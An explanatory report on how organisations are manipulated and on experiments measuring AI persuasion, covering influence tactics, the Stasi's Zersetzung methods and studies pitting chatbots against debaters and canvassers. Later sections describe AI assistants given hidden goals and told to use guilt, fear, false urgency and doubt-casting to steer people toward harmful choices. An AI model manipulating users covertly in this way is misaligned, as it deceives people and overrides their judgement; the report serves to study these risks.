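# AI and the manipulation of organisations and institutions

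## What counts as manipulating an organisation, and why does it work?

Manipulating an organisation means getting a company, public body or other group to do what the manipulator wants by interfering with how it makes decisions, instead of by making a good case. Familiar methods include flattery, claiming to have support from senior people, leaving awkward information out of a report, spreading rumours and making threats. These methods are much older than computers, but software can now write the flattering emails, the reports and the rumours.

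Language models and AI agents are the two kinds of software that matter most here. A language model is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of human writing to predict what comes next in a text. After further training to follow instructions, it can write a letter, summarise a file or hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as an email account or a web browser, that let it carry on with a task over many steps. An agent assigned to lobby a committee could look up the members, write to each of them, read the replies and write again.

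### Four ways to get a project cancelled

Suppose Ruth, a department head, wants her firm to cancel a project that her rival Tom runs. Helen, the director, makes the decision.

Ruth starts by pointing out that the project is eight months late and that two of the customers who asked for it have since bought something else. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, and Ruth's attempt is rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study that tested an AI model on about ten thousand people, describes rational persuasion as a process with transparent goals, in which evidence succeeds only if it survives the other person's scrutiny. Helen scrutinises Ruth's case, finds that Tom has a sound recovery plan, and keeps the project.

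So Ruth turns to flattery. For a fortnight she praises Helen's decisiveness in front of other people. Then, at the end of a long Friday, she raises Tom's project again and remarks that a weaker director would put this off. Nothing she has said is false, but Helen is now deciding while tired, and partly to live up to a compliment that has no bearing on whether the project is good. This is manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing or impairing their ability to reason.

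The following week Ruth tells Helen that the firm's largest customer will leave unless the project stops. The customer has said no such thing. Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) classifies it slightly differently, with rational persuasion, deception and coercion as the three main concepts around manipulation. The practical difference is that Helen could expose the lie by phoning the customer, whereas a well-timed compliment gives her nothing to check.

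Finally, Ruth threatens Helen that either the project goes, or the board hears about shares that Helen never declared. This is coercion, which is influence by threat or by removing a person's options. This time Helen's judgement is unimpaired and she sees exactly what is happening to her, but Ruth has made one of her two choices unbearable.

Real cases are harder to classify, and philosophers still disagree about where manipulation begins. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. In one family, manipulation bypasses the target's reason, usually because the influence is hidden. That fits Ruth's choice of a Friday evening, but it fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, since their targets almost always notice them. In another, manipulation is trickery: the manipulator tries to give the target a false belief,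 an undue fear or some other faulty mental state, as Iago does to Othello. But peer pressure and charm offensives need not involve trickery, and most people would still call them manipulative.

The remaining family of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Joining the accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978, covers nearly every example but does not explain what the examples have in common.

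Defining manipulation as bypassing *or impairing* reason covers most of these cases, including a nagger who wears down someone's resistance. The definition works least well for open social pressure that leaves the target clear-headed. If Ruth lets Helen know that she will sulk for a month unless Helen agrees, people will differ over whether that is manipulation or a small threat, and a workplace rule that depends on the answer will be hard to apply.

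### What research on influence at work has found

Management researchers studied the subject by asking people what they did. David Kipnis and his colleagues had 165 lower-level managers describe successful attempts to get something from a boss, a peer or a subordinate. According to *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the descriptions yielded 370 tactics, which Kipnis's team first sorted into 14 overlapping categories. The team then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that rise and fall together, to a 58-item questionnaire and arrived at eight categories: assertiveness, ingratiation, rationality, sanctions, exchange, upward appeals, blocking and coalitions.

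Gary Yukl and Cecilia Falbe revised the list to nine tactics, drawing on the targets of influence as well as the people exerting it. Yukl and later co-authors split off apprising and collaboration, making eleven. The table gives an example of each, spoken by Ruth. The scores come from Gibson and Chavez (2017), *Learning How to Influence Others*, a training module for business students, and run from 1, where the target will probably resist, to 10, where the target is likely to adopt the request as her own cause.

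| Tactic | What the influencer does | Ruth's version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeal | Links the request to the target's ideals | "We promised to build only what customers need." | 10 |
| Rational persuasion | Shows that the organisation gains | "Stopping now saves a year of costs." | 8 |
| Collaboration | Offers help in carrying out the request | "My team will handle the shutdown." | 8 |
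| Consultation | Asks the target to shape the plan | "How would you wind it down?" | 7 |
| Apprising | Shows that the target personally gains | "The board will notice that you saved money." | 5 |
| Exchange | Offers an unrelated favour in return | "I'll back your office move." | 5 |
| Ingratiation | Praises the target | "Nobody reads a budget as you do." | 5 |
| Personal appeal | Invokes friendship | "Do it for me." | 5 |
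| Coalition | Brings in colleagues who agree | "Talk to Sam, he thinks so too." | 3 (US); 5–6 (China, Switzerland) |
| Legitimating | Cites rules, precedent or experts | "Policy says late projects must stop." | 2 |
| Pressure | Demands, threatens, keeps checking | "Decide by five or I go to the board." | 1 |

The scores are the two teachers' interpretation of earlier studies, not measurements. They assume an American workplace and someone who uses the tactics competently, and they vary with culture, as the row on coalitions shows. Better evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues of 49 independent samples. According to Deaconu and colleagues' summary, rational persuasion, inspirational appeal, apprising, collaboration, ingratiation and consultation were all associated with better task outcomes. Coalition and exchange showed no significant effect, and pressure was reliably associated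 with worse outcomes.

The evidence doesn't establish that bullies and plotters fail. Gibson and Chavez note that people often turn to pressure and coalitions after an earlier attempt has failed, so both tactics are used unusually often on targets who have already decided to refuse. That may explain part of the tactics' poor record. The studies also measure whether the target did a task and did it well, but someone like Ruth doesn't need Helen's enthusiasm. Grudging compliance cancels a project just as thoroughly, and if Ruth only wants to stop Tom's work, months of quarrelling will do nearly as well.

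Deaconu and colleagues used eight of the taxonomy's tactics to word programming requests to five language models, and found that the pressure wording was associated with less correct and less secure code. They attribute this to patterns of language in the training text and do not claim that the models feel pressure. Still, when a firm gives work to such models, the tone of a request can change the result, as it can with people.

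### How an organisation differs from a person

The eleven tactics are ways for one person to influence another, mostly openly. An organisation can also go wrong in ways that no member notices, because each member has only part of the information. Helen cannot test Tom's product, interview his customers and read every file herself. She relies on signals, which are things she can easily see that usually accompany things she cannot. These include who is speaking, how much effort went into the case, how many people agree, what reputation they have, and what a trusted colleague tells her informally. Relying on signals is sensible, because checking everything would leave no time to make decisions. But it also allows someone who can fake them to influence her decision without winning the argument.

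Filtering is the hardest to notice of the tactics that exploit this. Ruth prepares a thirty-page briefing for the meeting, and it is entirely accurate. Helen takes its length as a sign that somebody has looked into the matter from all sides, when the briefing covers only one. Every briefing leaves things out, but cutting a file down so that it fits is different from cutting it down so that Helen decides against Tom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar distinction in the debate over "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. Its example is a crowded underground train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival for his job out through the closing doors.

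Inventing support makes a view seem more widely held than it is. Ruth gets four people to send Helen the same complaint in different words, or writes all four herself. When a campaign does this to a public body or the press, passing off a centrally run effort as spontaneous public feeling, it is called astroturfing. Complaints and letters also suggest effort, since each one seems to come from someone who cared enough to write.

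Borrowing authority means faking who an instruction or opinion comes from. A crude example is an email that appears to come from the chief executive. A slighter one is Ruth saying "legal are not happy with this" when she has spoken to nobody in legal. This is the dishonest version of the legitimating tactic in the table. The honest version scores low as a way of winning commitment, but a forged instruction from above only has to be obeyed until someone checks with the supposed sender.

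Setting colleagues against each other makes them misread one another's remarks. If Ruth tells Helen in confidence that Tom's deputy has doubts about her, and tells the deputy that Helen has doubts about him, each will hear the other's next remark as confirmation. Neither is likely to check with the other, because that would mean admitting to the suspicion.

The remaining tactic, using compromising information, attacks reputation. The information may be true, false or a mixture. If Ruth spreads it, she changes how much weight everyone gives to what Tom says, including what he says about the project. If she instead demands something in return for keeping it secret, the tactic is coercion and involves no counterfeiting.

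In most of these cases the organisation's procedure runs as it should. The meeting takes place, Helen reads the papers and consults her colleagues, and the minutes record good reasons for the decision. A later review that checks only whether everyone followed the procedure will find nothing wrong.

### A case from before AI: the Stasi and the peace circle

East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, turned these tactics into written doctrine. In the 1970s the country was seeking international recognition and signing human-rights undertakings, so arresting dissidents had become embarrassing. In 1976, Directive 1/76 set out an alternative called *Zersetzung*, roughly "decomposition". It aimed to have opposition groups "splintered, paralysed, disorganised and isolated" by stirring up differences among their members.

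BStU's *Die Methoden der Stasi*, teaching material from the agency that kept the Stasi's files, reprints the passage on methods. It recommends ruining a person's reputation by combining true, checkable claims with false ones that are believable and impossible to refute. Officers were to create mistrust and rivalry inside groups by exploiting individual members' weaknesses, and to keep groups busy with their internal problems. The passage lists anonymous letters, rumours, compromising photographs of real or staged meetings, and summonses to government offices on a pretext among the proven means.

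LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an essay from Brandenburg's state commissioner for the legacy of the dictatorship, describes an example. In 1983 the Stasi set out to break up a peace circle in the Pankow district of Berlin. The circle met in a parish church and depended on the congregation's agreement, so the plan targeted the congregation's trust in the pastor, who was active in the circle. Officers circulated photomontages that showed her partner as a deceived husband, to start a rumour of an affair. After four weeks she reported the matter to the police. The Stasi then had the police call in her friends and relatives, and strangers too, for questioning. Each interview spread the rumour further and gave it the weight of an official inquiry. When she tried to withdraw the complaint, the police refused, and they closed the case without result only months later.

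The Stasi used a different tactic on the circle's public meetings. Its staff attended in large numbers and used their turns to speak to steer and smother the discussion. They mainly wanted to make the meetings so dull that people looking for frank conversation would stop coming, and a room full of apparent citizens was enough for that.

In Jena the forged signal was a colleague's testimony. When the Stasi arrested several members of a dissident group in November 1976, it deliberately left one member, Siegfried Reiprich, free and did not question him. Interrogators told the others, or hinted, that he had testified against them. They reasonably believed it, since he was free and they were not. Some of them repeated the suspicion publicly after they were deported to the West, and it was cleared up completely only when the files were opened after the end of East Germany.

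It is hard to say how well the method worked overall. Brandenburg's commissioner considers the number of people harmed difficult to establish, and cites a 2007 estimate by a counterpart in Saxony of about 5,000 with lasting damage. The Stasi also had advantages that a scheming manager or foreign propagandist lacks, since it could give orders to the police and influence employers. A language model could have written the anonymous letters, but it could not have summoned the pastor's relatives to a police station. The work also took an enormous number of people. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the online archive of the ministry's records, officers had to draw up a detailed plan for each operation, and the minister or his deputy had to approve any that targeted a group or a prominent person. The ministry had about 189,000 informers in 1989, one for every 89 inhabitants.

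Some operations failed, and the commissioner's essay describes one in detail. Strangers began turning up at the home of the dissident Wolfgang Templin, each with a card in which he had supposedly answered their small advertisement and made the best offer. Goods were scarce in East Germany and small advertisements mattered, so the visitors were furious. Templin asked them for the cards and kept them. A single card was a convincing forgery, but anyone who saw a few dozen together could tell that something was wrong, so new arrivals became easier to calm as the pile grew. When he received notice of a freight delivery of live chicks, and detectives called to ask about the scale of his business dealings, he went public. The West German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a report, and the Stasi called the operation off. Reiprich's friends in Jena had no similar chance to compare evidence, because each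 of them heard the story about him alone, in a cell, from an interrogator.

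## Is AI a better persuader than people, and why?

Someone who wants to sway an organisation can use AI without officers or informers, but it helps only if its words change minds. Researchers usually test this by asking people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a chat with a person or an AI that argues for it. Answers drift a little even without persuasion, so a control group chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' answers afterwards, measured in percentage points, with one point equal to one unit on the scale.

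### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against people who persuade for sport or for a living. They preregistered all four of their experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data, and had support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

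The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and earned about £12 an hour. As each one arrived, software assigned them to a text chat of two to ten turns with either an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and the median chat lasted 14 minutes.

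The human persuaders included members of the public, elite debaters and professional canvassers. Some of the laypeople had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The debaters were world championship competitors, and each held about five practice conversations with real participants before the first experiment. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week in advance and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. Bonuses for the experts reached £1,000.

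The AI persuaders were six language models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three policy experiments, each was instructed to persuade by providing information.

AI was more persuasive than every group. It led laypeople by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the elite debaters by 4.6. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, so AI had nearly twice their effect. No individual in the first two experiments did better than the AI. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or good listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than they were.

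The rules of the contest favoured fast typists. Persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. Canvassers therefore had to retype any prepared paragraph for each person. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers.

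The fourth experiment measured donations, because participants give up nothing by moving a slider. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassing firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023, and 18 of its canvassers took part. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave more each. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received is a much smaller commitment than signing up to a monthly payment.

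### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters may have lost because they were unused to this particular game, despite being good at debating. So for the second experiment the researchers gave 43 of them a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their own past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments, but they still lost.

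The researchers then handicapped the AI, holding it to the message length and typing speed of the debaters. A delay is easy to impose. Length is harder, because models follow a word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day with this formula:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and ℓ is the new limit. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 over the first half of the experiment. The limit for the next day is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring the AI's overall average back to 51 by the end.

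The uncoached debaters' deficit is larger here than the 4.6 points above because the table compares each group with full-speed AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Points behind full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

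Slowed AI did about as well as the coached debaters, so most of the advantage seems to come from how much text AI can produce in a short conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think this text persuades through the number of checkable claims it contains, meaning statements that someone could look up and find true or false. Full-speed AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and slowed AI made about 12.

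Several results fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings most on questions about information. People scored its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7 points. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers also predicted each person's final opinion from the logarithm of the number of claims, which treats a rise from 10 to 20 claims like a rise from 20 to 40. After that, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made almost no difference (0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

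The evidence that speed and length together make AI persuasive is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. When the researchers changed the AI's speed and length, persuasion fell. But they did not change the number of claims while holding speed and length fixed, so some other property of long, instant replies could explain part of the effect. They also cannot tell why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it, as Helen did with Ruth's thirty-page briefing.

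### What changes a chatbot's persuasiveness

The connection with claims had appeared a year earlier, in a larger set of experiments without human opponents. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and varied the AI to find out which changes affected how persuasive it was.

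A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that campaigners rate highly, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions tested, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

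Training mattered too, particularly the later stage that shapes how a model responds to people. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's view. At each turn, the persuading system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot can therefore build one without a leading company's product and avoid its safeguards. Model size mattered less. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points.

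Personal information added very little to the model's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the model people's initial opinions and their reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 of a point to the 8.5 points they measured without it, and no method added more than one point.

A better-known result appears to point the other way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal data about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the pairs that did not tie. But this figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it combines any gain from the data with any advantage GPT-4 has without it. The other 2025 experiments compared the same systems with and without personal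 data, which isolates personalisation more cleanly, and they had far more participants.

### Whether the claims were true

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive settings produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points. Those conversations contained about 22 claims each, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

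False claims do not seem to be what makes AI persuasive. In one test, telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but the test was fairly weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 experiments provide stronger evidence for this. In them, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A persuader's rate of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

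In Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, takes a more cheerful view. If facts persuade people, he argues, that is good news about human reasonableness. He has a point, because the AI won without sinister tricks, and its instructions asked for information, not guilt or false urgency. But rational persuasion depends on people scrutinising what they are told, and few people can scrutinise 37 claims in 14 minutes. If people respond to evidence but cannot tell good evidence from bad, the quality of their beliefs depends on whoever set up the AI.

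### Where facts do less

Other experiments suggest that the claims explanation does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on American participants, with the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants as the issues. They borrowed the instruction to use facts and evidence from the 2025 experiments. In their second experiment it seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 slightly, but it nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from about 20 points to 11. (They counted the share of people who ended up on the AI's side, so their figures are not directly comparable with the ones above.)

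Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with how persuasive a conversation was. Urging a concrete step, such as ringing a state representative, had the strongest association. This is only a correlation, and the cause may run the other way, since a chatbot may start suggesting phone calls once the other person is already coming round. The model also rated how prominent evidence was on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than counting claims. Even so, the same instruction to add more facts made one model much less persuasive and others slightly more so, which means it doesn't work everywhere.

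Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses after a chat with an AI. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the chat raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

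In the second of these experiments, the researchers gave the AI one of eight strategies. The strategy based on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the techniques reached 23.7 points, and having people plan when and how they would sign reached 21.2. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better at getting people to sign.

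An exploratory analysis suggests why. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did. If that carries over to Ruth and Helen, Ruth would need an AI that can argue if Helen believes in Tom's project. But if Helen is already inclined to cancel it and keeps putting off the decision, Ruth would need only something that gets Helen to sign the form this week.

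### Why earlier studies found a tie

The 2026 results seem surprising given a review published only months earlier. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, covering 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. It found no clear difference. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of people's answers, and the plausible range ran from slightly worse than people to slightly better.

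One reason for the difference is that Hölbling and colleagues covered older models. They stopped searching on 22 May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons use GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two more come from an earlier experiment by a team that included Chen, Kalla and Le, which found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertisements. When the three repeated the comparison with newer models, AI was more persuasive. On immigration, the chatbots moved people by 20 points, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, against about 6 for an advertisement, although the researchers had to take the advertisement's figure from the earlier experiment and adjust it. These comparisons favour AI, because a chat goes on for several turns and the advertisement lasts at most a minute. But advertisements had the same disadvantage in the earlier experiment,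 which found no clear difference.

The format also differed. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message written by an AI or a human. A person writing one message has time to include as many facts as they like, so AI loses the advantage it gets from speed. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Hölbling and colleagues also found that conversations favoured AI more than single messages did, after controlling for model and topic. However, their analysis fits five explanatory factors to 12 data points, and it finds that GPT-3 outperformed GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

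The studies also measured success differently. Two recorded only how effective readers thought a message was, which can differ from whether it changed their minds. The results are compatible, since older models writing single messages did about as well as people, and newer ones do better in live text conversations.

The newest models in the expert contest were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 performed best. The final conversations took place on 13 May 2026, so the results don't cover models released since. A newer model's general ability is not a reliable guide to its persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, Grok 3 was less persuasive than a version of GPT-4o that was probably much smaller, and two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their training. A company could therefore make its next model more or less persuasive without changing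 its general ability.

### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions a median of ten months after their chats. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the chats to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

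In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 after about four and a half months and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave the second time.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and people who return to a survey months later may differ from those who don't, although AI's remaining lead held up when the researchers adjusted for this. The effect also faded in the earlier 2025 experiments, where between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, compared with about a seventh of AI's effect after ten months in this follow-up. The 1.9 points that remained suggest that the original effect was real, because people who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so for ten months.

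Fading is a serious limit for a national campaign that wants lasting changes of opinion, unless repeated conversations renew the effect, which these experiments did not test. It often matters less in an organisation. If Helen cancels Tom's project while she is persuaded, it stays cancelled even if she has returned to her old opinion by the following spring.

### From paid strangers to colleagues

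None of these experiments took place in a workplace, where AI would probably be less persuasive for several reasons. The participants were talking to strangers, whereas Helen has known Ruth for years and has an opinion about how far to trust her. Helen also hears from Tom, while the participants heard only one side during the chat. A false claim about the project's budget can go unchallenged in a 14-minute chat with a stranger, but that is less likely in a meeting with the finance manager. The participants were also paid to sit through a long discussion. Helen can close the window, and a stranger's chatbot may never get past her firm's login pages and spam filters.

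These experiments also involved lower stakes than a decision for which someone will have to answer to a board. The most consequential act in them was giving away £1 or signing a petition. It isn't obvious whether higher stakes make people easier or harder to persuade. People with more to lose may check more carefully, but they may also be busier and more dependent on what others tell them.

The researchers cite two experiments suggesting that meeting in person, which sounds like people's clearest advantage over AI, may help less than expected. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and the other found that skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. The researchers accept that rapport and standing may count for more in a courtroom or a negotiation.

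The most important difference is that the contest kept people and AI apart, while people in an office can use AI to persuade each other. Ruth can ask a language model for the case against Tom's project, paste the best parts into an email and send it under her own name. Helen then reads dense AI writing with the trust she gives a colleague. The researchers blocked pasting so that they could compare humans with machines, so their figures don't directly measure this combination. If the explanation based on speed and volume is correct, the combination should remove much of the debaters' disadvantage, at least in writing. Tom can do the same, and the researchers leave open whether widely available AI would favour those who are already powerful or their smaller rivals.

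Personal knowledge may also affect persuasion differently in a workplace. The 0.43-point gain came from a political profile and a short explanation of someone's opinion. Ruth knows that Helen is tired on Fridays, wants a seat on the board and is still embarrassed about an earlier project that ran over budget. Most of this is irrelevant to whether Tom's project is good, and if Ruth gave it to a model, the model's approach would resemble her earlier flattery and timing more than the fact-heavy arguments in these experiments.

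## When do AI systems manipulate people, and does it work?

The AI that beat debaters and canvassers had instructions to persuade by giving information. Someone like Ruth could instead tell a chatbot to hide its goal from the user or to exploit guilt and fear. Researchers measure such a system's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative cues, identifiable moves such as a false deadline or an appeal to guilt. They also measure its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it.

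### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured when Google's Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people and whether it works. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants gave their views before and after learning more about the subject.

How participants learned more depended on their group. One group chatted with a version of Gemini that had a covert goal, such as turning the person against a policy, and was told to use manipulative cues to reach it. Another group's version had the same kind of goal but was not told to use the cues, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group had no AI and instead turned over cards printed with arguments. The cards also favoured one side, so the study compares a one-sided chatbot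 with something like a one-sided leaflet.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, blaming an out-group, casting doubt on the people and sources around someone, and casting doubt on that person's own perception. Ruth would be casting doubt on Helen's sources if she told her that the finance team always buries bad news, and on Helen's perception if she insisted that Helen had misremembered last month's meeting.

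The researchers scored only the policy conversations, using another language model to mark manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The most common cues were fear, blame and guilt. These rates are approximate, because the marking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set with many borderline ones.

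After the conversation, the researchers asked participants for two commitments. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and give up some of their bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake what appeared to be a real £1 on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, and could then ask to see an adviser and give up bonus money for a trial pack. Participants believed that their money was at stake, and learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

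The table gives percentages calculated from the study's published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or the AI promoted.

| Topic | Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
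| Finance | Staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

AI did best on finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides. On policy it also raised petition signatures, from 34% to about 40%, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. On health, the AI with only a covert goal was no better than the cards at changing people's minds, and it was worse at strengthening a preference they already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons. The health cards were written as focus group reviews and worked unusually well, and participants found the health chatbot repetitive and poorly informed, perhaps because safety training kept it close to its script.

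Using more manipulative cues did not reliably make the AI more successful. In the policy chats, Gemini used cues at more than three times the rate when told to manipulate than when given only a covert goal, but it did not do significantly better on any of the four outcomes. Across all three topics, the instruction to manipulate significantly improved three of the twelve outcomes, two of them in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy chats, so it isn't known whether Gemini manipulated more where it succeeded more.

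People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their sources or blamed an out-group. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already refusing.

The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a one-sided chatbot changes minds than that manipulation does. Honest arguments may account for much of the shift, which is why the researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". In the policy chats, more than nine in ten replies from the AI given only a covert goal contained no manipulative cues, so a firm that screened messages for threats and false deadlines would have missed most of what moved people.

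Results also varied by country. India differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay, although their beliefs had strengthened less. The comparisons combine the groups, so they can't show whether Indian participants were more open to the AI or simply more willing to agree to a request. A British or American test doesn't reliably predict how the same chatbot would do elsewhere.

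### Assistants with a hidden agenda

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult GPT-4o about either purchases or emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each problem came with one good response and three harmful ones. For criticism, the harmful responses were avoiding the issue, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the responses, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

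Some study participants had a neutral assistant, while others had one whose instructions awarded it 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. On purchases, they switched in about 62% of cases with the manipulative assistant and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one. The paper's results section and abstract give different figures for the neutral assistant, but the gap is large with either.

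A third version of the assistant also had a list of established manipulation tactics, but it was no more effective than the version without the list. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough for an assistant to manipulate people. However, the version without the list was still told to reason about each user's vulnerabilities and given their personality test results. An assistant with only a sales target might do less harm. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

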